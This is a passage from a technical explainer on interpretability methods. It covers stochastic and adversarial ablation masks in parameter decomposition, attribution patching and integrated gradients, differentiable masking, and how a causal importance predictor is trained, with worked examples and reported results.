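In stochastic ablation, a trained network predicts an importance $g$ for each subcomponent at each position in the text. Each importance gets its own random number $r$ between 0 and 1, which gives a mask $g + (1-g)r$ between $g$ and 1. The target model runs with these masks, and training adjusts both the subcomponents and the predictor to reduce the KL divergence of the masked model's output from the original output.

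Training can't normally adjust a number through a random draw. Bushnaq and colleagues solve this with the standard reparametrization trick, drawing $r$ first and then calculating the mask from it. With $r$ fixed, raising the importance $g$ by a small amount raises the mask by $1-r$ times that amount, so training can calculate whether a higher $g$ would have reduced the damage.

A single draw per training step worked about as well as several. The choice of which matrices to mask mattered more. The 2025 method combined a loss that masked every matrix with one that masked a single matrix at a time, and the second needed a separate forward pass for each matrix. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues instead picked a random number from 1 to 24 at each position and masked that many of the model's 24 matrices. This covers both cases and every number in between, in one forward pass.

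Random masks rarely test heavy removal, because they almost always leave about half of the supposedly unimportant weight in place. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 has an average mask of 0.5, and the average across thousands of such subcomponents barely changes from one draw to the next. If all 9,972 live subcomponents of the small language model had an importance of 0, their average mask would be within 0.01 of 0.5 in nearly every draw.

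The choice of test also affects the importances that training produces. Suppose A and B have the same importance $g$, and training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of $1.5g$ for each of them.

| Test used in training | Squared error | Importance with the lowest total |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate both as far as $g$ allows | 0 | 0 |
| Random masks, on average | $1.5(1-g)^2$ | 0 |
| Worst masks | $9(1-g)^2$ | 0.83 |

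With this penalty, training on random masks leads to the mistake described above. The random masks do reveal some damage, but the average error of 1.5 is smaller than the penalty of 3 for keeping both components. Training on the worst masks keeps most of both components.

### Searching for the worst masks

Bushnaq and colleagues search for harmful masks by projected gradient ascent. Starting from some set of sources, they calculate how the reconstruction loss would change if each source moved slightly, then move every source in the direction that increases the loss. If a source leaves the range from 0 to 1, they move it back to the nearest end, which keeps every mask within its permitted range. They then repeat these steps.

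When A and B both have an importance of 0, each mask equals its source. A search that starts with sources of 0.6 and 0.5 and moves each by 0.05 times its gradient finds the worst case in three steps.

| Step | $a$ | $b$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 5.53 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The search can also fail. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, the gradient is zero and neither source moves, although a random start would almost never make them exactly equal. The problem is more serious when D and E are both wrongly given an importance of 0. The output doesn't change unless their masks sum to less than 1, so half of all random starting points lie in a flat region where the gradient is zero. An adversarial search therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst damage. It can show that a set of importances is invalid, but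 finding no damage doesn't show that the set is valid.

Running a full search at every training step would take a lot of compute, so the 2026 method carries the sources over from one step to the next. Each training batch has 64 slots for texts of 512 tokens, and every subcomponent has its own source at every position of every slot, about 1.3 billion in total. When new texts fill the slots, the optimizer updates the old sources twice to increase the loss. It then runs the model a third time and uses the result to update the sources again, while training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictor to reduce the loss. Over 400,000 training steps, each source gets 1.2 million updates.

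These persistent sources take little compute, but Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they are not a principled solution. The sources might get stuck at a poor local maximum during training, and the adversarial loss would then look low even if much worse masks existed. For evaluation, they start with fresh sources on each batch and allow more steps. They recommend a smaller step size as the number of steps rises, so that the search can tune the masks more precisely.

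Training weights the adversarial and stochastic losses equally. The stochastic loss mainly keeps training from stalling early on, but also from focusing so heavily on the worst masks that average performance suffers.

### When the worst case asks too much

Networks can hold more circuits than they have neurons, which is called superposition. The circuits overlap, so those not in use on an input still add a little noise. The network can tolerate this noise because the contributions from different circuits are unrelated and mostly cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues want to count the unused circuits as unimportant, but they can't do so under a strict worst-case test.

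Suppose that 1,000 unused parts contribute to the output, half of them +0.01 each and the other half −0.01. With all of them in place, or all of them removed, the total is 0. Under random masks, the total has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The worst mask keeps the 500 positive parts and removes the 500 negative ones, which shifts the output by 5. For $n$ parts of size $\varepsilon$, the two figures are

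$$\text{random: } \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{12}} \qquad\qquad \text{worst: } \frac{\varepsilon n}{2}$$

so the worst case grows much faster with the number of parts. If the output may move by 0.2, all 1,000 parts pass in about 97% of random draws. The strict definition lets only 40 of them have an importance of 0 if the rest have to stay whole. An explanation of the output would then include 960 parts that do almost nothing.

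Bushnaq and colleagues respond by making the evaluation search use the same sources for all the texts in a batch. A mask that exploits the noise on one input should then do little on the others, while a mask that exploits a real mistake in the decomposition should do damage on many of them. In the example, the worst mask for one input would typically shift the output on a second, unrelated input by only about 0.16. A standard estimate for random matrices gives an approximate upper limit on the typical (root-mean-square) shift that one mask can cause on $B$ unrelated inputs:

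$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{n}{B}}\right)$$

For 128 inputs the limit is about 0.6, far below the 5 that a mask can achieve on one input.

Sharing the sources has drawbacks. The result depends on the batch size, because a smaller batch leaves more room to exploit noise. The search can still exploit noise that follows the same pattern on many of the texts. And real mistakes that affect few inputs barely change the average that the search is trying to increase. If A and B wrongly have an importance of 0 on just one text in a batch of 128, an error of 9 on that text adds only 0.07 to the average.

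During training, by contrast, each slot in the batch has its own sources, which persist while the texts change. The optimizer typically moves each source by about 0.01 per update, or 0.03 per batch, so a source needs dozens of batches to cross its range. This is too slow to adapt to the noise in any one text.

### Results for a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well their 67-million-parameter model predicts text under several kinds of mask. The figures in every row except the first leave out the remainders, which are the parts of the weight matrices that the subcomponents don't cover.

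| Masks | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (target model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only importances above 0 kept | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importances above 0.1 kept | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used directly as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importances above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through training the target model was when it had the same loss. Progress slows late in training, so even a rise of 0.01 in cross-entropy is equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 makes the model about as good as it was 12% of the way through training. This sounds worse than the rise in cross-entropy, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about a fifth.

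Bushnaq and colleagues' method replaces nearly all of a model's weight matrices and recovers between 8% and 27%. They compare this with a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, which recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The two models differ so much that the comparison is not very informative, and they note that it is fair only if both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

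Random masks do less damage than removing all the unimportant subcomponents, as expected if the masks leave about half of the unimportant weight in place. Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have improved the last four rows by optimizing for them directly, but chose not to because even a lookup table like the one in the previous section can score well on a fixed set of masks.

Adversarial masks are much more damaging. The table shows the KL divergence from the target model on a batch of 128 texts.

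| Steps of the adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random masks gave a KL divergence of 0.24. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. A model that assigns the same probability to all 50,277 tokens would have a KL divergence of about 8, if the target model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. Text generated under 20-step masks still makes some sense, but somewhere between 80 and 160 steps the ablated model becomes worse than the uniform model because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens.

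The search ablates subcomponents only as far as their predicted importances allow, so these results show that the importances don't meet the strict definition. The damage was still growing at 320 steps, so the true worst case is unknown.

Mistakes that affect many positions, or later layers that amplify small changes, are more likely to be the main cause than harmless noise. If each subcomponent has one source for the whole batch, as the paper's notation indicates, the search had about 39,000 sources to set and 65,536 positions to damage. By the estimate above, the most damaging shared masks would then make unrelated noise less than twice as large as it is when a random half of the parts is kept. The estimate is rough because nearby positions share much of their context and contributions don't add up in a network with four layers.

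To see what the adversarial loss contributes, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a control without it, using an otherwise identical training configuration. The model trained with the adversarial loss had a much better cross-entropy when the sources were small, that is, when the ablations went nearly as far as the importances allowed. This is expected because random masks almost never put many sources near 0 together.

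The control may exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training. The two reconstruction losses each had a weight of 0.5, so dropping one would halve the weight on reproducing the output unless the other was increased. The penalties on importance would then have been relatively stronger in the control, which could by itself have pushed importances too low. A control with twice the weight on the stochastic loss would separate this effect from that of removing adversarial training. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that without adversarial training, a search can find masks that do worse than random guessing. But a search of 160 steps finds such masks in the adversarially trained model too, so this result alone doesn't distinguish the two versions.

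Training against varied masks does seem to help with removals that weren't chosen to be harmful. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their decomposition with transcoders, auxiliary networks that replace a multilayer perceptron with a sparse set of learned features. They trained the transcoders to reproduce the model's final output. The best transcoder trained on activations from the intact model raised cross-entropy by only 0.18 when tested on the same kind of activations. When transcoders trained this way received activations altered by earlier replacements, cross-entropy rose by between 2.9 and 3.5.

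The decomposition raised the cross-entropy by 0.32 to 0.42 under both conditions, and also when only one perceptron was replaced at a time. It was less accurate than the best transcoders under the conditions those transcoders were trained for, but much more consistent. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this consistency to the variety of masks used in training, but note that the decomposition also uses the target model's own architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the masks.

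### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how strict the requirement has to be, so they suggest asking which ablations a researcher would realistically perform, and on which inputs. If those ablations are unlikely to be harmful, complete robustness may not be necessary. Even a harmful ablation may be acceptable if the model still behaves as expected on the vast majority of inputs.

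This practical standard gives the right result for both invented examples. As the previous section showed, combining the explanations of two inputs can keep A but leave out B. If A and B wrongly have an importance of 0 on the first input, this produces the worst possible error of 9 on that input, so the mistake can matter in ordinary use. Combining explanations would also keep some of the 1,000 noisy parts, but which ones it kept would not depend on the sign of their noise on this input. The typical shift would be at most 0.16, so the noise correctly counts as harmless under this standard.

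It is less clear whether the small language model meets the standard. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 tests one explanation at each position. Combining the explanations of ten positions would keep at most about 2,050 of the 9,972 live subcomponents, roughly a fifth. Random masks differ from this combination because they leave about half of everything in place, and adversarial masks differ because the search picks them for the damage they do.

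A direct test would keep the subcomponents that are important at each position, plus those that are important at several other randomly drawn positions. It would need only one forward pass per draw, and it should report the worst results as well as the average. To improve the adversarial search, Bushnaq and colleagues similarly propose concentrating it on combinations of subcomponents that matter for other texts in the batch. They say it remains unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations.

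The practical standard also assumes that researchers don't optimize the ablations they perform, but they often do, for example when they search for the fewest subcomponents that preserve an answer. Such a search favours any mask that gives the desired output, including one that works only because the importances are wrong. It can therefore find the same weaknesses as an adversarial search, despite having a different goal. A sensible rule would require robustness against at least as much optimization as the researcher plans to use, which would make 20 steps a weak test.

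Failures on a few inputs matter little for a general account of how a model closes brackets, but they matter more when someone removes dangerous knowledge from a model and needs the removal to hold on unusual inputs too.

The number of steps needed to do a given amount of damage depends on the search as well as the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their search as relatively primitive and expect that better ones are possible. A better search might do as much damage to the same decomposition in 20 steps as theirs does in 320. Comparing the robustness of two decompositions therefore requires the same search method, step size and batch size for both.

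## Cheaper substitutes for measurement: gradients and fitted masks

The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 38,912 subcomponents, each with its own mask at up to 512 positions. Removing them one at a time would take about 19.9 million forward passes for a single full-length text, or five and a half hours at 1,000 passes a second. Training the decomposition used more than 25 million texts.

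Even then, removing subcomponents one at a time would miss redundancy and cancellation. At an average position, 205 subcomponents have some importance, and they form $2^{205}$ subsets, or about $5 \times 10^{61}$, including 71 million with exactly four members. Researchers therefore estimate the effects of removals from gradients, or use an optimizer to search for a good set of masks.

### Many removals from one gradient

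Attribution patching uses the slope of the output to estimate what patching or ablating a component would do. Let $M(a)$ be the measured score when a component has the activation $a$. Changing the activation by $\delta$ has the effect

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ contains the slopes of the score, and $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term. For zero ablation, $\delta$ is $-a$.

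A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope for every activation in the network at once, so one forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of zero-ablating each component. Patching from another prompt needs one more forward pass to get the replacement values.

The same two passes cover the subcomponents of a weight matrix. If $x$ is the matrix's input and $y$ its output, the slope of the score with respect to a subcomponent's mask is

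$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial m_c} = \big(V_c^\top x\big)\,\big(U_c^\top \nabla_y M\big)$$

The first factor is the inner activation, and the second is how fast the score rises as the matrix's output moves along $U_c$. Removing the subcomponent lowers its mask from 1 to 0, so the estimated effect is minus this product. Computing all 19.9 million estimates takes two passes in total, plus multiplications that need little compute.

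Attribution patching doesn't work with the KL divergence from the intact model's output. That divergence is 0 when nothing is ablated and can't be negative, so the intact model is at a minimum, where every slope is 0, and every component would get an estimate of 0. The method needs a score that can rise or fall from its intact value, such as a logit difference or the log-probability of one token.

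### Where the slope misleads

In the six-component network, the gradient estimates for A, B, C and F are exact because the output is linear in their masks. D and E affect the output through $\min(1, D+E)$, which is flat when both are present. Each therefore gets an estimate of 0, which is correct for removing either one alone but wrong for removing both.

Estimates for single removals can be wrong too. Suppose that on another input D supplies 0.9 and E supplies 0.4. They sum to 1.3, so the term is at its limit of 1 and its slope is 0.

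| Removed | Real effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| D | −0.6 | 0 |
| E | −0.1 | 0 |
| D and E | −1 | 0 |

The estimate also depends on the starting point. Starting with D present makes D look useless, but starting with D absent overstates its effect. When D is absent, the term is 0.4 and its slope is 1, so the estimated effect of restoring D is +0.9. The real effect is +0.6, because the term reaches its limit before D is fully restored.

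Attention heads have a smoother version of this problem. The softmax that turns their scores into weights is nearly flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after the underlying score has increased by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001, that is an increase of 6.9, and the slope at the starting point barely indicates that the weight would become large.

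### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the average slope along the straight path from the original activation to its replacement:

$$\delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\, dt = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

In the example, the slope is 0 as D falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and 1 as D falls from 0.6 to 0. The average slope is two thirds, and multiplying it by the change in D, −0.9, gives the correct effect of −0.6.

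The equation holds for any smooth score, because adding up the slopes along a path always gives the total change. This property, called completeness, means that integrated gradients applied to one component at a time are an indirect way of measuring the ablation effect. Approximating the integral takes perhaps 10 or 30 gradient evaluations, whereas ablating the component takes one forward pass.

The method saves computation only when one path serves many components. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a variant in which the whole input moves gradually from one prompt to the other, and the averaged gradients provide estimates for all components. With a shared path, completeness no longer guarantees that any single estimate is right. If D and E in the worked network fall from 1 to 0 together, each gets an estimate of −0.5. These estimates sum to the joint effect of −1, but removing either component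 alone has no effect.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with real mean ablations. In five copies of a tiny transformer trained on bracket sequences, the correlation between attribution patching and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 and was negative in three copies. In Pythia-70M, the correlation across six blocks was 0.05, and the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small. Integrated gradients with 32 steps had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects in Pythia and more than 0.9995 in the tiny models.

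The high correlations are weak evidence that integrated gradients are useful, because McCann moved one component at a time. He notes that completeness makes this comparison an identity, so the correlations measure only how accurately 32 steps approximate the integral. The Pythia test also used only eight sequences of 128 tokens.

The low correlations are more informative, but they may be specific to measuring the training loss. McCann attributes them to small, noisy gradients once training has converged, and a simple argument supports him. After convergence, slightly shrinking a block's output weights doesn't change the average training loss to first order. Shrinking those weights is the same as slightly ablating the block towards zero, so the first-order estimate for zero ablation, averaged over the training data, must be close to 0 for every block, however much removing the block would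 raise the loss. The same holds for mean ablation if the block has a trained bias. The argument doesn't apply to a logit difference on chosen prompts, because training hasn't minimized it.

### How close the estimates come

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated effects with those from real patching for 14 pairs of models and tasks. For each pair, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest real effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of real effects. They also tested a correction that adds the second term of the expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$. The table shows some of the results, with integrated gradients calculated separately for each component.

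| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second term | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | not run |

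Attribution patching's error ranged from 7% to 69% across the 14 pairs. In GPT-2, its estimate for one head that detects repeated names was too low by a factor of 4.4. It ranked that head 27th, while real patching ranked it 7th. The correction raised the head to 12th.

The second term usually helps, but it more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John task. Zhang and Wang explain that the change in activation was too large for a single expansion. They reduced the error to 18.0% by splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each. The correction would also fail for $\min(1, D+E)$, because a flat line has no curvature.

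Completeness implies that integrated gradients for a single component should approach the real effect as the number of steps grows, yet errors of 41% and 64% remain on factual recall. Too few steps doesn't seem to be the cause, since the five-step correction gives almost the same figures, 40.7% and 64.4%. Using about 40 steps instead of 10 didn't reduce the error for Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John task either. Some of the reported error may therefore come from a mismatch between the change the researchers measured and the one they estimated, rather than from the linear approximation.

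The correction may not save much compute either. It takes two backward passes for each head on each prompt, or ten in the five-step version, while patching a head directly takes one forward pass. Zhang and Wang suggest using it only for components flagged by a reliability score, which compares the size of the second term with that of the first. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Patching the flagged components directly would be exact and would apparently take less compute.

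Zhang and Wang traced the errors to curvature in the rest of the network, which was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function (correlation 0.04). Correcting for the neuron's own curvature left errors above 750%, worse than no correction. One therefore cannot judge how reliable an estimate is by inspecting the component alone.

The reliability of attribution patching also varies between models of the same type. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in two models that control robots. The correlation between the two methods' results was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5.

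Such differences are a reason to measure some components directly in every model. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses a small sample of real measurements to correct the other estimates. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so if the estimates in the sample are typically 0.03 too low, adding 0.03 to every unmeasured estimate should bring most of them closer to the true values. The remaining measurements go to the components with the largest estimates.

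In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, correcting the estimates from a sample lowered the average error by 17–26% with 256 measurements per layer, compared with measuring only the components with the largest estimates for the same computing time. The sample has to represent ordinary components. When the correction came from the components with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine tests.

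Reusing corrections from earlier prompts was less dependable. It cut the error in average effects by 75–79% for factual recall but raised it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the Mary-and-John task. On single prompts, the remaining errors were about 1% of the total real effect, so attribution patching with some direct checks can work well for individual neurons. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates for single components don't show that a circuit is right when many components change together.

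The choice between gradient methods can matter a lot for circuits. Li and Subramani selected circuits using attribution patching and integrated gradients, and the importance of the circuits of heads and perceptrons differed about fivefold between the two methods.

### Decomposing weights with gradient attributions

Braun and colleagues needed the importance of every component on every training input for their 2025 method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Exact values would have taken a forward pass for every combination of ablations, so they used gradients. If $\theta$ is the vector of all the network's weights and $P_c$ is the part that belongs to component $c$, the first-order estimate of the component's effect on output $o$ is

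$$\nabla_\theta f_o(x) \cdot P_c$$

Braun and colleagues calculated the attributions from one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each output. This is manageable for a toy network with five outputs, but the small language model has 50,277 outputs at every position. They suggested that using random combinations of outputs might reduce the number of backward passes to one.

The method then ran the network with only the highest-scoring components and trained those to reproduce the output. The limit on the number of components applied to a whole batch of inputs, so one input could use more than another, but researchers still had to choose the limit in advance.

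The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks. In their 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues, who all helped invent the method, identified three problems that made it impractical for larger networks.

One problem with full-size components is the memory they need. The small language model has about 28 million weights in the matrices that the team later decomposed, so 9,972 components of that size would take up about 280 billion numbers. All 38,912 rank-one subcomponents together need fewer than 150 million.

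The method also fixes the number of components per input, and it found the right mechanisms only when that number was set within a narrow range. If every input uses two mechanisms, a limit of one component pushes training to merge mechanisms that occur together, while a limit of three leaves room to split a mechanism in two. Researchers know the right number for a toy network, but for a language model it is part of what they want to find out.

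The third problem is that gradients can misjudge which components matter. In the worked network, the attributions of A, B and C are 3, −3 and 2, while D, E and F all get 0. Keeping the three components with the largest attributions, ignoring sign, gives an output of 2 instead of 3. Allowing a fourth component doesn't reliably help, because D, E and F are tied and the method might pick F. These errors also affect training, because the attributions determine which components training adjusts on each input.

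Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradients in the 2026 version of the method, but to trace how strongly one important subcomponent directly affects another on a given prompt, not to decide which subcomponents are important. They multiply the gradient between the two by the first subcomponent's activation and its causal importance, and block the paths through all other subcomponents. They warn that these attributions describe only the network's behaviour near one input, and that saturated attention can make them unrepresentative.

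### Masks fitted by gradient descent

An optimizer can adjust many masks at once and recalculate the slopes after every step, rather than relying on the slope at a single point. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) used this approach to find small groups of neurons that control a choice between two words, whereas earlier work had ablated neurons one at a time.

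They studied an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads a text one word at a time, with 1,300 hidden units. On a sentence where the model prefers a singular verb, for example, they looked for a few units whose values they could change to make it prefer the plural. If $h$ contains the model's hidden values, the altered values are

$$\hat{h} = (1-z)\odot h + z \odot b$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Each entry of $z$ is 1 for a unit that the researchers replace and 0 for one that they leave alone, and $b$ contains the replacement values, which the optimizer also learns. The optimizer minimizes the probability of the preferred word $d$ divided by that of the alternative $t$, subject to a limit on the number of replaced units:

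$$\min_{z,\,b} \; \sum_x \frac{p(d \mid x, \hat{h})}{p(t \mid x, \hat{h})} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|z\|_0 \le k$$

The expression $\|z\|_0$ counts the altered units. In practice, De Cao and colleagues turned the limit on this count into a penalty whose weight rises while the count is too high.

Gradient descent can't adjust a value that must be either 0 or 1, so the researchers drew each entry of $z$ from a distribution that spans the range from 0 to 1 but often produces exactly 0 or 1. The optimizer adjusted the distribution, and the entries gradually settled at 0 or 1. The researchers also added a KL penalty to discourage changes to the model's other predictions.

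Replacing an average of five units at the subject of the sentence reversed the choice between singular and plural in 88.8% of cases. Replacing an average of 3.3 units, the same ones at every word, reversed it in 99.3%. The search took half an hour, compared with 3.6 to 5.2 hours for a standard method that tries random selections and favours those that work.

The fitted set varied across 25 runs with replacement at every word. Three units appeared in every run, and three others appeared in 32–56% of runs. Redundant units could produce this pattern, as D and E would if either one were enough.

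De Cao and colleagues' method also differs from ablation in its purpose. The values in $b$ are meant to change the model's answer, whereas Li and Janson's optimal constant is meant to remove a component's information with as little damage as possible. De Cao and colleagues' result therefore shows which units can control the choice of verb, but the model might still choose correctly without them.

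Cao, Sanh and Rush proposed a related method, subnetwork probing, in the same year. It fits masks to a pretrained model's weights to find a small part of the network that can do a chosen task by itself.

### Using the mask or bounding it

An optimizer that looks for important components can treat the fitted numbers in two ways. The simpler is to use them directly as the masks. If $g$ contains the fitted numbers, $D$ is the damage to the output and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, the objective is

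$$\min_g \; D\big(m = g\big) + \lambda \sum_c g_c^{\,p}$$

This tests one ablated network for each choice of $g$. The alternative is to treat each number as the lowest value that a mask may take, and to test masks anywhere between that value and 1:

$$\min_g \; \max_{r} \; D\big(m = g + (1-g)\,r\big) + \lambda \sum_c g_c^{\,p}$$

Here the damage comes from the worst choice of the sources $r$. Averaging over random choices instead gives the stochastic version. Only the second objective matches the definition of causal importance.

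The two objectives give very different answers for the worked network. Suppose the output must stay at 3 and $p$ is 1.

| Use of the fitted numbers | Components kept | Sum of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| As the masks | A | 1 |
| As lower limits | A, B, C, and D or E | 4 |

Keeping A alone gives an output of 3 at the lowest penalty, so an optimizer will tend to find that coincidence. The second objective rules it out, because restoring B or C would change the output. This objective also correctly handles the redundancy that a single gradient misses. If the optimizer starts with D and E both at 1, the penalty lowers them to 0.5 each and stops there, because cutting their sum below 1 would cause damage.

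Bushnaq and colleagues tried both approaches on single prompts in their 2026 paper, keeping the subcomponents fixed and fitting only their importances. In one prompt, "The princess lost her crown", the model has to predict "her" after "lost". Using the fitted importances as masks left six subcomponents, while using them as lower limits for both random and adversarial masks left 150.

The penalty on importances was also eleven times as heavy in the first fit as in the second. That alone would make the first set smaller, so the different use of the numbers explains only part of the gap in size. The smaller set reproduces the prediction when everything else is absent, but not under every mask that its importances allow.

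Fitting importances to a single prompt takes far less compute than testing every removal. The larger fit took 2,000 steps, each with one random mask and a four-step adversarial search, for a total of roughly 12,000 forward and backward passes. But the result applies only to that prompt and that prediction, so every new prompt or prediction needs its own fit. Fitting the 25 million texts used in training would take about 300 billion passes, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues train a single network to predict importances for any input.

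## Training a network to predict causal importance

Unlike most predictors, the causal importance function is trained without the right answers, because obtaining them through removals would take too much computation. The function predicts an importance for every subcomponent, and the training procedure draws masks from the ranges that these predictions allow. The resulting error in the target model's output indicates whether the predictions were too low, while a penalty on high predictions pushes them down.

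### One training step

The simplest version is the 2025 method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which trains the subcomponents (the vectors $U_c$ and $V_c$) and the causal importance function together. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Run the target model on a batch of inputs. Save its outputs and the activations that reach each weight matrix.
2. Add up the subcomponents of each matrix and compare the sum with the original weights. The mean squared difference is the faithfulness loss, which concerns only the weights and is separate from mechanistic faithfulness.
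3. Feed the saved activations to the causal importance function, which returns an importance $g$ for every subcomponent on every input.
4. Add up $g^p$ over the subcomponents to get the minimality loss.
5. Draw a random mask for every subcomponent, as in stochastic ablation, and run the model again with the masked weights. The distance between the new outputs and the saved ones is the reconstruction loss.
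6. Use the gradient of the weighted sum of these losses to adjust the subcomponents and the causal importance function.

The weighted sum is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_l \Big\| W^l - \sum_c U_c^l V_c^{l\top} \Big\|^2 + \beta\, D(\text{masked}, \text{original}) + \lambda \sum_{l,c} \big(g_c^l\big)^p$$

where $l$ numbers the weight matrices, $N$ is the number of weights, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are fixed numbers that the researchers choose.

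Suppose that at one training step of the six-component network, C and F each have a current importance of 0.6 and every other component stays in place. If the random source $r$ is 0.25 for each, both masks are 0.7. C normally contributes 2, so the output falls from 3 to 2.4 and the squared error is 0.36.

Raising C's mask reduces the error at a rate of 2.4. The mask rises by $1-r$, or 0.75, for each unit of importance, so raising C's importance reduces the error at a rate of 1.8. With $p=1$ and $\lambda=0.3$, the penalty grows at a rate of 0.3, so the step raises C's importance. F contributes nothing, so its mask doesn't affect the error, and the penalty lowers its importance.

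In a real run, the optimizer changes the weights of the causal importance function rather than setting each importance value directly. A correction made on one input therefore carries over to similar inputs, including ones that never appear in training.

### Why neither loss works alone

If these steps continue with many random draws, the importances settle at the following values.

| Losses in use | C | F |
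|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 1 | any value from 0 to 1 |
| Minimality only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0 |

If trained only on the reconstruction loss, the function can return 1 for every subcomponent on every input, which leaves the model intact but doesn't show which subcomponents matter. The minimality loss alone is lowest when the function returns 0 everywhere, whatever the target model does. Neither solution depends on the input, so trained importances are informative only because the function has to trade off one loss against the other.

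Without the faithfulness loss, the subcomponents could drift until they formed a different network that gives the same outputs but needs fewer parts. The importances might then be correct for that network rather than for the original one.

### Importances stuck at 0 or 1

The causal importance function first produces an unrestricted number $z$, which a hard sigmoid then clips to the range from 0 to 1. An ordinary sigmoid only approaches these limits, so no subcomponent would get an importance of exactly 0 and count as fully removable. But the hard sigmoid is flat outside this range. If $z$ is −0.3, a small change in $z$ leaves the importance at 0. The gradient is therefore zero, and training can't raise the importance of a subcomponent that was wrongly set to 0.

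In 2025 Bushnaq and colleagues made the sigmoid "leaky" by giving its flat parts a slope of 0.01. When they calculated masks, a $z$ of −0.3 became −0.003, so the reconstruction loss could still raise $z$. When they calculated the penalty, a $z$ of 1.4 became 1.004, so the minimality loss could still lower $z$. They reasoned that slightly negative masks should be harmless, because if a subcomponent doesn't affect the output, setting its mask slightly below zero usually won't affect it either.

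Negative masks made training unstable, so in the 2026 method, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the mask at exactly 0 when $z$ is negative and use the slope only to compute the gradient. They let through 1% of the gradient, and only if it would raise $z$, because otherwise $z$ could keep falling.

Random masks also keep the subcomponents trainable. Even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 is usually only partly ablated, so the gradient can still correct its vectors. Braun and colleagues' earlier method corrected only the top-ranked components on a given input. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect this made the method fragile, because small changes in ranking switched whole components in and out of training.

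### What the exponent does

The exponent $p$ determines the importance values at which the minimality loss is steepest. The table shows the final importances of C and of an extra component that contributes 0.4, with $\lambda$ still at 0.3.

| $p$ | Importance of C | Importance of the small component |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0 |

At $p=2$ the penalty is steep near 1 and almost flat near 0, so it pulls C well below 1 but never fully removes the small component. At $p=0.4$ the penalty is gentle near 1 and very steep near 0, so the importances separate into two groups.

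However, starting training with a low exponent would be risky. At $p=0.4$, if C's importance fell below about 0.006, the penalty would pull it down harder than the reconstruction loss pulls it up, and the network would keep treating C as unimportant even though the output needs it. This doesn't happen at $p=2$, which is probably part of why Bushnaq and colleagues find large exponents easier to optimize.

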